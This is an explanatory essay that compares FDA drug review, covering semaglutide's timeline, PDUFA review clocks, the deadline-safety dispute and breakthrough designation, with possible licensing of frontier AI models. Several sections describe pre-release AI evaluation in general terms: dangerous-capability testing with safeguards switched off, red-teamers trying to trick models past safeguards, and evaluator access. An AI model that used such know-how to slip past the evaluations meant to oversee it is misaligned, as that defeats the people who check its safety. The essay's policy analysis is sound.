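# Expedited drug review as a model for fast licensing of frontier AI

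## How drugs and frontier AI models are reviewed before release

In drug review, a public regulator decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency assesses the drug and the European Commission grants the licence. Both systems put the burden of proof on the company before the first sale, and gathering that proof usually takes years. Some patients cannot wait that long, so regulators have created faster routes, known as expedited programmes.

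Frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their day, go through a shorter process before release than drugs do. Their developers test them for dangerous abilities and then release them. Some people want developers to need a licence before release, as drug makers do, and an obvious objection is that this would cause delay. Whether expedited drug review answers that objection depends on which parts of an ordinary drug review take the most time and what reviewers do during them.

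### One drug from laboratory to decision

Ozempic (semaglutide), a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes from the Danish company Novo Nordisk, is a convenient example. The FDA reviewed it on the ordinary schedule and published much of the file.

Work on a drug starts in the laboratory and in animals. In *Cross-Discipline Team Leader Review*, William Chong, the FDA official who drew the semaglutide file together, lists toxicity studies of up to twelve months in monkeys and two-year cancer studies in mice and rats. Thyroid tumours became more common in both mice and rats, which Chong treats as a known concern with this class of drug. Before testing a drug in people, a company files an investigational new drug application with the animal results and a plan for human trials. FDA staff judge whether it is reasonably safe to go ahead. An institutional review board, a panel of scientists and non-scientists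 at the hospital or research institution, must also approve the trial plan. Trials can start 30 days after the company files unless the FDA orders a hold, according to *How Compounding Pharmacies Fill Critical Gaps in Pediatric Drug Development Processes*. Novo Nordisk's permission for semaglutide took effect on 19 October 2008.

Human testing then runs in three phases, for which the FDA gives typical sizes. Phase 1 usually enrols 20 to 80 healthy volunteers to find the most frequent side effects and, often, how the body breaks the drug down. Phase 2 enrols a few dozen to about 300 patients and gives preliminary data on whether the drug works, often by comparing it with a placebo. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to about 3,000 people and covers different populations, doses and combinations with other drugs. Semaglutide's phase 3 programme was larger, with more than 8,000 adults in eight trials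 by Novo Nordisk's count. One of those trials followed patients for two years to rule out added cardiovascular risk.

After the trials, the company submits a new drug application with all the animal and human data, the analyses, and a description of how it makes the drug. Novo Nordisk submitted its application on 5 December 2016. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept an application for review. At this stage it doesn't judge the drug itself, but it can refuse an application that is incomplete, for instance because a required study is missing.

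Chong reviewed the drug with a team of 26 other people, including chemists, a toxicologist, statisticians, a device specialist and an ophthalmologist. One small problem was that users picked the wrong one of Novo Nordisk's two proposed injector pens because both could deliver a 1 mg dose, so the company changed the pens. A harder problem was an unexpected result in the two-year trial, where patients on semaglutide had more complications of diabetic eye disease. The FDA took this finding to an advisory committee of outside experts, who voted 16 to 0 for approval with one abstention. Chong called the finding concerning but thought the drug's benefits outweighed it, partly because doctors can monitor and treat the condition.

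The FDA approved Ozempic on 5 December 2017. If the reviewers had found the application inadequate, the agency would have sent a complete response letter explaining the deficiencies. The company could then have corrected them, asked for a hearing or withdrawn the application.

### Where the time went

The FDA had to calculate the length of these periods for the patent office, and reported 2,970 days of testing and 366 days of review in the Federal Register (2019). The meeting dates in the FDA's *Administrative and Correspondence Documents* for the drug make it possible to divide these periods further.

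| Stage of semaglutide's development | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testing up to the end-of-phase-2 meeting | 19 October 2008 | 9 June 2010 | about 20 months |
| Planning and running phase 3, preparing the application | 9 June 2010 | 5 December 2016 | about 6½ years |
| Filing check, review and decision | 5 December 2016 | 5 December 2017 | 12 months |

So 89% of the time between permission to test and permission to sell went into producing evidence. This share is based on calendar days, so it includes any months the company spent planning, recruiting or deciding. Counting the laboratory and animal work before October 2008 would raise it.

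Semaglutide was fairly typical. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, collected dates for 340 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. For the 144 that went through none of the programmes for speeding up development, the median time from the application to test in people was 7.2 years to the application to sell and 8.3 years to approval. The difference of about a year is only a rough estimate of the review time, because subtracting the two medians does not give the median review time. The sample excludes drugs that failed, and where the FDA's drug database gave no start date, the researchers looked for one in patent extension notices, a trial registry or Google. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* puts the median FDA review at 9.9 months for 2012 to 2022, including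 faster priority reviews. Sandra Kweder, when she was deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said: "It's the clinical trials that take so long".

The FDA's review took one of the just over nine years that semaglutide spent in development and review, so saving more than a year would have required shortening the work done before the application.

It is hard to tell from outside how the FDA used the review year. The agency approved the drug on its goal date, the deadline for its review, which for a drug like this falls ten months after the 60-day filing check. Reviewers finished with manufacturing by late July and with the injector device by the end of August, but the main clinical review was not ready until late November. These completion dates do not show how long each file waited before someone started on it, or whether the review needed twelve months or took that long because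 the deadline allowed it.

### What a review establishes

A quick review can establish the same thing as a slow one if the reviewers ask the same questions and apply the same standard of proof, and if the people who decide are equally independent.

The FDA checks whether a drug works for its proposed use, whether it is safe, whether the company can make it to a consistent quality, and whether the label tells doctors and patients what they need to know. Because all drugs have side effects, the FDA calls a drug safe when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

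A company must show that its drug is effective by "substantial evidence", which US law defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would allow qualified experts to fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. A well-controlled investigation compares patients on the drug with similar patients on something else, so that improvement that would have happened anyway is not credited to the drug. This standard is usually interpreted as requiring two large controlled trials, as in Biotility's *drug development overview*, a University of Florida teaching page. Since 1997 the statute has also let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence. For semaglutide, Lungu (2017), in *Clinical Review*, examined the design and then the results of six of the phase 3 trials individually before assessing them together.

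The FDA tolerates different levels of risk under the same standard. Woodcock and Marks wrote *Delivering Promising New Medicines Without Sacrificing Safety and Efficacy* as directors of the two FDA centres that approve medicines. They accept more serious side effects in a drug for a fatal disease with no treatment, but expect a new drug for high cholesterol to be very safe because patients already have many alternatives. They insist that expedited drugs meet the same statutory standards as other drugs, and attribute the growing use of expedited programmes to Congress creating more of them and to a changing mix of drugs and diseases. They are defending the agency against a charge of loosened standards, so their paper is good evidence of what the FDA intends but weaker evidence of how it reviews each drug.

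The company designs and pays for a drug's trials and gives the FDA the data, but the FDA independently checks the data and judges the results. Its investigators visit trial sites and compare the forms sent to the company with the underlying medical records and laboratory results. The agency has put the number of these inspections at 300 to 400 a year, of which about 3% find serious problems such as falsified data. Advisory committees add outside opinion, which the FDA usually follows.

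### Three ways to save time

Queue time is the time an application spends waiting for reviewers rather than being reviewed. A passport form may wait three weeks for a clerk who then spends twenty minutes on it. An express counter gets the form to the clerk sooner, and the clerk checks the same documents in the same way. Unless the office hires more clerks, everybody else's form waits a little longer.

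The data requirement is the evidence a developer must produce before the regulator can decide. Reducing it can let the regulator decide sooner, but with less information. Similarly, a bank that asks a new shop for one year of accounts instead of three can lend two years earlier, but it knows less about the borrower.

Sequencing is the order in which people produce, submit and examine the evidence, including which steps run in parallel. A building inspector who checks the wiring as soon as the electrician finishes, while the roofers are still working, shortens the job without skipping any checks. If the owner then moves a wall, the inspector has to come back.

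Shortening the queue need not change the substance of a review, and changing the order of the steps doesn't either, as long as someone still examines the finished whole. Requiring less data is the time saving most likely to affect the standard of proof, and the semaglutide eye finding shows what might be lost. In the two-year trial, the excess of eye complications appeared early, so a much shorter trial might have caught it, but only the full two years showed that it persisted. Even two years left open whether it would later reverse. In an older trial of intensive blood-sugar control, eye disease also worsened at first but reversed after about three years, and Chong could not say whether semaglutide patients would follow the same course.

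### What happens before an AI release

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable that exist at the time, so a model can leave the frontier when a competitor releases a better one. Developers train a model over weeks or months, using computers to adjust its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its behaviour. They save versions called checkpoints along the way. The version that the public will use has the final weights.

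A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release. Capability tests measure how much the model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Evaluators give it exam-style questions and practical tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. They often switch off the safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They also supply tools and allow repeated attempts, because a weak set-up would make the model seem less dangerous than it is. In a few studies, novices attempt a task with the model's help while a comparison group works without it, which is about as close as the field comes to a controlled trial.

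In safeguard testing, testers act as attackers and try to coax or trick a model with its safeguards in place into giving help it is supposed to withhold. The developer compares the results with thresholds it wrote down beforehand, adds protections where it thinks they are needed, and usually publishes a summary called a system card. The developer's own staff do most of this work, sometimes with outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or METR, a non-profit.

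The review of a frontier AI model before release requires less evidence than a drug review. The tests look for harm, and nobody has to show that the model is beneficial. There is no equivalent of the "substantial evidence" standard for drug approval. A reassuring result often means that evaluators did not find a dangerous ability in the time they spent looking, which varies. The developer produces the evidence and has usually made the release decision too, although a 2026 US executive order now addresses government review.

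In both fields, the version tested may differ from the version released. Drug companies sometimes make one batch for trials and end up with slightly different chemistry when they scale up, and Kweder's rule is that "the product that's going to be marketed is the same product that they tested". In a mild case of this problem, Novo Nordisk planned to sell semaglutide in a different pen from the one used in the phase 3 trials, and the reviewers accepted it because the differences were cosmetic. AI evaluators who start early have to test a checkpoint, and further training can change what the model is able or willing to do. They can't quickly tell from the two sets of weights whether the difference matters, so they have to guess unless they repeat the tests on the final weights.

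Tests of AI models run on computers, with no patients to recruit and no disease to follow for two years, and much of the work takes days or weeks. A year of review added about an eighth to the time Novo Nordisk spent testing semaglutide in people, but a year-long review of an AI model would take many times longer than the testing.

### The pace of releases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. These releases came 45, 39 and 21 days apart. The gaps within each product line were longer, with 84 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and 60 days from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many benchmarks into one capabilities index, found that the lead on the index changed hands about every seven weeks.

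The FDA's filing check can take longer than the seven weeks between the releases of Fable 5 and Opus 5. If Fable 5 had entered an FDA-style process on its release date, the agency could have taken until 8 August just to accept the application, two weeks after Opus 5 came out. A ten-month review after that would end in June 2027. A developer in that position loses its lead to any competitor outside the system, and the regulator risks ruling on a model that most users have stopped using.

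Developers choose how quickly they release models, and a licensing requirement would change their choices, which some supporters of licensing would count as a benefit. Reviewers also would not have to start from scratch with every release. If Fable 5.1 is a modest revision of Fable 5, a reviewer could rely on the earlier file and test mainly what has changed, provided the developer can show that the rest stayed the same.

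## Priority review and the review clock

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. In 1991 the average review lasted 33 months, and the agency faced no consequences for missing a deadline.

Congress changed this with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Drug companies pay a fee when they apply, the FDA spends the money on reviewers, and in return it commits to deciding most applications by a fixed date. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Congress has to renew the law every five years, and before each renewal the FDA works out new goals with the industry and public stakeholders. The president signed the sixth renewal on 30 September 2022, according to the FDA, and it expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA's proposal for the next renewal would keep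 the main review goals, HMP Global Learning Network reports.

The fees grew into a large part of the agency's income. In 2021 industry fees of all kinds supplied $2.8 billion, or 46% of the FDA's budget, according to Research!America's *PDUFA Fact Sheet* (2022). The fees also gave the FDA a reason to meet its deadlines, because if it missed them it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that it used to pay staff, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). The same paper reports that the FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. That period begins eleven years before the law, so the fees can't account for all of the growth.

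### Ten months or six

*PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out the FDA's current review goals. The agency aims to approve or reject 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6 months. If the FDA has never approved the active ingredient, the clock starts when the 60-day filing check ends, so the goals amount to 12 and 8 months from submission. For a new version of a known ingredient, the clock starts when the FDA receives the application.

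A drug qualifies for the shorter review clock if it treats a serious condition and would significantly improve safety or effectiveness, according to the FDA's *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014). The company requests priority review when it submits the application, and the FDA answers within 60 days. Some drugs qualify by other routes, including certain new antibiotics and antifungals for serious infections. A company can also earn a priority review voucher by winning approval for a drug against certain tropical diseases or rare childhood diseases. It can then use the voucher to get a faster review of a different drug, even one that offers no improvement.

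Suppose the FDA receives an application for a new drug on 4 January 2027. Under the current goals, the two calendars look like this.

| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| FDA receives the application | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 |
| Last day for minor parts that the FDA agreed to take late | 3 February 2027 | 3 February 2027 |
| Filing check ends and the clock starts | 5 March 2027 | 5 March 2027 |
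| Last day for a letter on early problems and the planned timetable | 19 March 2027 | 19 March 2027 |
| Latest intended date for an advisory committee, if there is one | 5 November 2027 | 25 July 2027 |
| Goal date | 5 January 2028 | 5 September 2027 |
| Goal date after a three-month extension | 5 April 2028 | 5 December 2027 |

Priority review is four months shorter than standard review, and most of the reduction comes before the advisory committee of outside experts meets. Between the filing check and the committee meeting, reviewers have eight months under standard review and less than five under priority review. After the meeting, they have two months under standard review and six weeks under priority review to weigh the committee's advice, settle the label and decide whether to approve the drug.

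The FDA can extend a goal date by three months if the company submits substantial new material during the review, such as a major study report, or if reviewers discover an unlisted factory that they need to inspect. It can do this only once in each round of review. If the FDA rejects the drug and the company resubmits, a new clock of two or six months starts, depending on how much the company had to change.

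No law obliges the FDA to meet a goal date, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes, and if the date passes, the company still can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Some AI licensing bills would instead allow a model's release by default if the regulator missed its deadline. The FDA told Savara, a company with an inhaled treatment for a rare lung disease, that it would miss the goal date of 22 November 2026 and gave no replacement, according to BioSpace's *FDA will miss rare decision deadline for Savara candidate after three-month delay* (2026). It had already extended the review by three months because it treated Savara's answers to its questions as a major amendment. Savara's shares fell 18%. A missed date counts against the FDA's 90% target for the year, but after that the agency has much less reason to hurry the application,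 as Carpenter and colleagues observe.

### What the shorter clock leaves alone

Priority review comes too late to reduce the data requirement, because a company asks for it when it submits the application, after the main trials are over. The FDA also applies the same standard of proof and the same completeness rule to priority applications as to standard ones. The full report of a phase 3 trial has to arrive with the application. A company can send only small items later, such as an extra three months of data on how well the drug keeps, and only if the FDA has agreed beforehand.

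Under priority review, FDA staff review much the same application in six months instead of ten, so the application must spend less time waiting, more people must work on it, or the same people must work harder. Published dates don't show how much each contributes to the four-month reduction, but some of it probably comes from other applicants waiting longer. That seems fair when the priority drug is for patients who have no other treatment.

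Four months would have been only about 4% of the time that semaglutide spent in development and review.

A shorter clock could still make decisions worse, even with the same evidence, if reviewers run out of time to examine it properly. Researchers at Harvard and the FDA argued about this for several years.

### Approvals moved to the deadline

Reviews became much faster after 1992. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by KFF Health News. The median for 2012 to 2022 was 9.9 months, but part of the difference arises because a few very long reviews raise an average much more than a median. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reports that median review times in 2025 matched the PDUFA goals.

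The new reviewers and the new deadlines arrived together, so the overall fall doesn't show which of them caused it. The timing of approvals is more informative. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the chance, in each month of review, that the agency would approve a drug that was still waiting. Before the law, the chance of approval in month six was low. For priority drugs submitted after the law, it was about eight times higher in month six, when the review deadline fell, than in month four. By month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold.

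The review deadline for standard drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997. Approvals peaked in month 12 under the first deadline and in month 10 under the second, although the drop after month 10 was not statistically significant. Extra staff might have sped up all approvals, but they would be unlikely to explain why the peak moved with the deadline.

Douglas Throckmorton, then a deputy director at the FDA, acknowledged at an industry conference in 2008 that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

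### Whether last-minute approvals are less safe

Bunching matters mainly if decisions made in the last weeks are worse than the others. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before the deadline with all its other approvals. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if its label later gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind in the United States, or if it left the market. They first reported such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest.

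FDA staff could not reproduce these numbers, and FDA economist Clark Nardinelli replied in a letter. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. His corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

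That is about 13 drugs compared with 11. The correction added only four or five drugs to the comparison group, but it cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. The direction of the finding did not change, but a result that shifts this much when a handful of labels are recounted is fragile.

The 2012 paper re-examined the question with a more careful design. Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, and compared those approved in the last two months of the clock with those approved at any other time. They adjusted for the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's record of approvals and the disease itself. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Safety alerts were also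 more common. Matching near-deadline drugs to others with similar characteristics gave broadly similar results.

These estimates are very imprecise because withdrawals and new boxed warnings are rare. The paper's standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.2 to 9 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. An effect near the bottom of either range would be modest.

The paper's proposed explanation for the effect is that reviewers settle the label and take outside advice near the end of a review, so these jobs suffer when the deadline is close. US government inspectors reported in 2003 that FDA staff were worried about a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go to an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before the law. Among drugs with deadlines, those approved in the last two months before the deadline seemed less likely to have had a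 committee meeting, but the difference was significant in only one of two models. If hurried labels are the problem, some of the later boxed warnings corrected the labels of drugs that deserved approval anyway.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the question after the 2012 paper. They report several clear errors in that paper's data and say it left out obvious confounders (other factors that could produce the same pattern). With cleaned data and some of those factors included, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Neither side was neutral, since Nardinelli had written the FDA's reply in 2008 and Carpenter was defending his own result.

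The difficulty of the drug is a plausible confounder. Reviewers can finish a simple file early, while a drug with worrying side effects keeps them arguing until the last week, and that drug would be riskier than average even without a deadline. But difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the files that ran past the deadline were presumably among the hardest, and including them in the comparison group should have narrowed the gap.

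Some later researchers treat the link as fairly well supported. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that associate faster approvals with more safety events after approval. Such events are common in any case. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports, second-hand, that about a third of the novel drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. That is far above the rate in either of the 2008 groups, presumably because of a broader definition or a longer follow-up.

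Both sides of the dispute report the bunching of approvals, but the safety effect is unproven. The studies rest on few events and partly faulty data, and the link disappeared in one reanalysis. The reanalysis doesn't rule out a real effect, though, because a test on so few withdrawals could easily miss one. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, because patients got drugs sooner.

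The FDA also reviewed all of these drugs before October 2012, when it began starting the clock for the most novel drugs after the filing check instead of on receipt, which gave reviewers two more months. The FDA now also intends to finish its main reviews before a late meeting with the company. For drugs without an advisory committee, that meeting is generally at least three months before a standard goal date and two months before a priority one. Both changes should ease the rush at the end, but they may not remove it. Semaglutide's reviewers had the extra two months, but the main clinical review was not ready until days before the goal date.

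### Too few reviewers in 2025 and 2026

The FDA lost many staff in 2025 through layoffs and early retirement offers. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, while the president's nominee for commissioner was awaiting confirmation. Earlier that year, the agency had secured 600 of the roughly 2,200 people it was trying to hire, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). Both centres that approve medicines were by then on their sixth director since January 2025. During this period the agency launched a pilot of one-to-two-month voucher reviews, which it appears to have quietly paused, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

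The FDA's output held up better than one might expect. BioSpace counted 79 FDA decisions in the first half of 2026, against 85 a year earlier, and approvals of novel drugs rose from 19 to 26. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told the outlet that such counts lag because today's decisions depend on work staff did months ago. He also thought the 2025 figure might be unusually high because staff had hurried to finish pending work amid the layoffs.

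Estimates of the effect on goal dates disagree. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets estimated that the FDA met around 75% of its deadlines in the second half of 2025, well short of the 90% target, according to BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026* (2026). But *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reports that the FDA met nearly all its goals for novel products in 2025. Both could be right if the delays fell mainly in the second half of the year, or mainly on applications for existing drugs. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies suspected "bandwidth issues" at the agency in Savara's case, though they also described missed dates as rare. Overall, there is reasonable evidence of some slippage and little sign of a collapse.

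The shortage developed while companies were paying for reviewers under PDUFA. Fees can fund posts, but they don't stop a government from cutting staff or make experienced people stay.

### A review clock for AI models

A review clock for frontier AI models would need enough reviewers to meet it. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act gave the FDA both its deadlines and the money for more staff. An AI regulator given only deadlines would have to either miss them or review models less carefully, and the drop in care would be harder for outsiders to notice than a missed deadline. The US government's AI testing centre has a tiny fraction of the FDA's budget. Developers could pay similar fees, which would help as long as the fees did not give the regulator a reason to please them.

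Priority review helps an applicant only if most applicants don't get it. Few companies make frontier models, and each would call its next release urgent. The FDA gives priority to drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments. An AI regulator might similarly give priority to releases that make models safer, such as a version that fixes a known flaw in the safeguards, and review models that are only more capable than their rivals in the normal order.

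The FDA starts the clock for a novel drug only after the filing check, and a major addition to the application can push the goal date back. An AI regulator could start its clock when evaluators have working access to the final weights, and extend it if the developer then substitutes a further-trained version. If the clock started when a developer announced its plans, the developer could use up the review period by handing over the model late.

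AI reviewers would probably bunch their decisions at the deadline too, leaving some of the most important work for the last days. In a 30-day review, evaluators might find a weakness in the safeguards in week two and receive the developer's fix in week four, with only a day or two left to attack the fixed version. The regulator could set earlier deadlines for finishing the main tests and submitting fixes, much as the FDA tries to finish its main reviews before the late-cycle meeting. It would also need the FDA's rule that a product isn't approved automatically when the agency misses its deadline, because otherwise a developer could gain by sending its fix as late as possible.

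## Breakthrough therapy designation

Priority review helps only after the main trials are over, but in 2012 Congress gave the FDA a way to help much earlier. If early results suggest that a drug is far better than existing treatments, the company can ask the agency to designate it a breakthrough therapy. FDA staff then help the company plan the rest of the drug's development.

### What a company has to show

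To qualify, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition, and preliminary evidence from patients must indicate that it may be a substantial improvement over available therapy, usually the approved treatments doctors currently use. The improvement must be in a clinically significant endpoint, such as death, irreversible harm or serious symptoms. The FDA also accepts some indirect measures that predict these outcomes.

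The evidence usually comes from phase 1 or phase 2 trials. The FDA prefers a trial that compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo, but it will consider one without a comparison group if its patients do much better than similar patients did in the past. Whether an improvement is "substantial" is a matter of judgement. A cancer drug that makes tumours disappear where the usual treatment only shrinks them could qualify, and so could a drug that works about as well as existing drugs but avoids one of their serious side effects.

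A company can apply for the designation as soon as it has permission to test the drug in people. The FDA prefers to receive requests before the end-of-phase-2 meeting, where it discusses the large trials with the company. It answers requests within 60 days. It can withdraw the designation if the drug stops qualifying, for instance because a larger trial shows a smaller benefit. The company can still finish the trials and may win approval, but it loses the extra attention, which the FDA wants to reserve for drugs that qualify.

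The FDA gives the company developing a designated drug intensive advice on its trials, starting as early as phase 1. Senior managers and experienced reviewers take part, and the FDA may appoint a project lead to coordinate its doctors, statisticians, toxicologists and manufacturing specialists. The company may also be able to use rolling submission, sending in finished sections of its application early, and the drug may later qualify for priority review.

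Fast track, an older designation from 1997, requires less evidence than breakthrough therapy and offers fewer benefits. The company has to show only that the drug has the potential to meet an unmet medical need, and early in development animal results or a plausible mechanism can be enough. The company gets more frequent meetings with the FDA and possibly rolling submission, but not the commitment of senior staff.

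### How advice shortens development

Suppose a company has a drug for a rare lung disease that steadily destroys patients' ability to breathe and has no other treatment. In a phase 1 trial of 25 patients, breathing improves in most patients on the high dose and in none on the low dose. The company gets the designation and brings its plans to the FDA.

The company wants to start with a year-long trial of three equal groups taking a placebo, the low dose or the high dose. The reviewers say it can drop the low dose, which already looks ineffective. The trial then needs a third fewer patients, and if its length depends mainly on recruitment, it finishes in about eight months.

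The company plans two large trials after that. Because the disease is rare, both would have to recruit from the same few patients, so the second would add about a year. The FDA may agree to a single trial, with other evidence to confirm its result and an independent committee reviewing the data early.

Finally, a manufacturing reviewer notices that the company plans to change factories after the trials, and asks for tests showing that the two factories make the same product. Without this advice, the company might have learned about the missing tests from a rejection letter. It would then have had to do the tests, resubmit and wait two or six months for another review.

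Dropping the low dose loses little evidence, and asking for the factory tests early loses none. Dropping the second trial loses more, because nobody will find out whether the result can be repeated.

AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug osimertinib went from first patient to approval in two years and eight months. The company treated that patient in March 2013, received the designation in April 2014 and won approval in November 2015. The FDA relied on two trials without comparison groups, in which tumours shrank in 59% of the 411 patients. AstraZeneca was meanwhile running a trial against chemotherapy, which later showed that osimertinib held the cancer back for a median of 10.1 months, against 4.4 months on chemotherapy.

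The designation doesn't fully explain this speed. The drug had a large effect, and the FDA used accelerated approval, which allowed approval based on tumour shrinkage rather than longer-term benefit. The FDA's advice to companies is mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much difference it made.

### Whether it worked

Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* that the programme shortened clinical development by 23%. They compared similar types of drugs before and after the 2012 law, according to *Speeding the Development and Approval of Breakthrough Drugs*, a summary by the US economics research organisation NBER. A 23% cut to the 7.2-year median development time of ordinary drugs would save about 20 months, while priority review saves four. The comparison is rough, because drugs that earn the designation might have moved faster than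 the median anyway.

The researchers also found that trials became less complex and that inexperienced companies benefited most. This suggests that advice produced at least part of the saving, since experienced companies already know much of what the FDA will ask for.

Researchers found that patients on an approved breakthrough drug were no more likely to have an adverse reaction than patients on a matched drug outside the programme, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But they couldn't assign the designation at random. Cancer treatment was also changing quickly in these years, so some of the progress in a before-and-after comparison could have had causes other than the law.

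In 2018, Thomas Hwang, Jonathan Darrow, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues examined whether cancer drugs with the breakthrough designation were better than other new ones. They studied all 58 new cancer drugs the FDA approved from 2012 to 2017, 25 of which had the designation. The median time to approval was 5.2 years for the breakthrough drugs and 7.1 years for the others.

The study found no significant difference in benefit between breakthrough cancer drugs and others. Breakthrough drugs delayed the growth of cancer by a median of 8.6 months and the others by 4.0 months, but the study covered so few drugs that chance could explain the gap. Tumours shrank in 37% of patients on breakthrough drugs and 39% on the others. Serious side effects and deaths from causes other than the cancer were also about equally common in the two groups.

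The 8.6 months could reflect a real advantage that the study was too small to confirm, but the response rates show no sign of one. However, the FDA compares a drug with existing treatments for the same disease, and a 37% response rate would be excellent in a cancer where nothing else works but poor in one that usually responds. The study gives patients good reason not to read "breakthrough" as a promise of a better drug, but it doesn't show that the FDA designated the wrong drugs.

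### Objections to the programme

Early trials are small, so luck can make an ordinary drug look impressive. Suppose a cancer drug truly shrinks tumours in 30% of patients. In a trial of 20 patients, the drug has about a 5% chance of shrinking tumours in at least 10 of them. If 20 companies each tested such a drug, one of them would probably have a result that looked like a breakthrough. The FDA accepts that some designated drugs will disappoint, and later applies the ordinary approval standard to the full data. A mistaken designation therefore mostly wastes reviewers' time, as long as the later trials are large enough to expose it.

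Trials may be too small, though, if the programme encourages companies to shrink them. Xconomy's *If You've Got a Real Breakthrough, the FDA Wants To Talk* (2013), written soon after the law passed, warned that shorter and smaller trials might miss harms that appear in a wider population. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 500. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people would produce six cases on average, while a trial that gives it to 300 has a 55% chance of producing none.

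The safety result from Chandra and colleagues is reassuring about common side effects, but comparing overall rates could easily miss a rare one. The FDA usually answers that dying patients will accept more risk. That argument holds up well for osimertinib's first patients, but less well for people with milder disease who take the drug later.

The programme also involves FDA managers more closely in designing the trials they later judge. After years of helping to design a drug's trials, they may find it hard to conclude that the trials failed. But the FDA also advises companies outside the programme, and agreeing on a trial's design before anyone has seen its results makes it harder for either side to change the criteria for success afterwards. Neither study measured whether reviewers became more lenient towards drugs they had advised on.

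### Agreeing tests while an AI model is training

For AI, similar advice would begin before a model is finished. Evaluators would test an early checkpoint and agree with the developer on which dangerous capabilities to look for, how hard to try to draw them out, and what result would require stronger safeguards. If the checkpoint was far from being able to help with a biological weapon, they might agree to skip a long study with novices, as long as quick tests of the final weights gave a similar result. If it was close, the evaluators could start recruiting for the study and the developer could start work on the safeguards.

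The FDA gives its closest attention to the most promising drugs. An AI regulator with few staff would do better to focus on the models with the largest expected jump in capability, where surprises are most likely.

The value of early agreement depends on the quality of the tests. Drug trials can count deaths, but evaluators have no equally solid measure of what a model will do in the world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the settings tested. Evaluators would therefore need the right to add tests late, even if this delayed the developer somewhat.

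### The promise of embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators usually get access late and see little. METR (2026) had ten business days of remote API access to test Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. It gave the model five tasks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

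Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and about the same internal access as its own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic put other evaluators on lower tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest tier and needs permission to publish.

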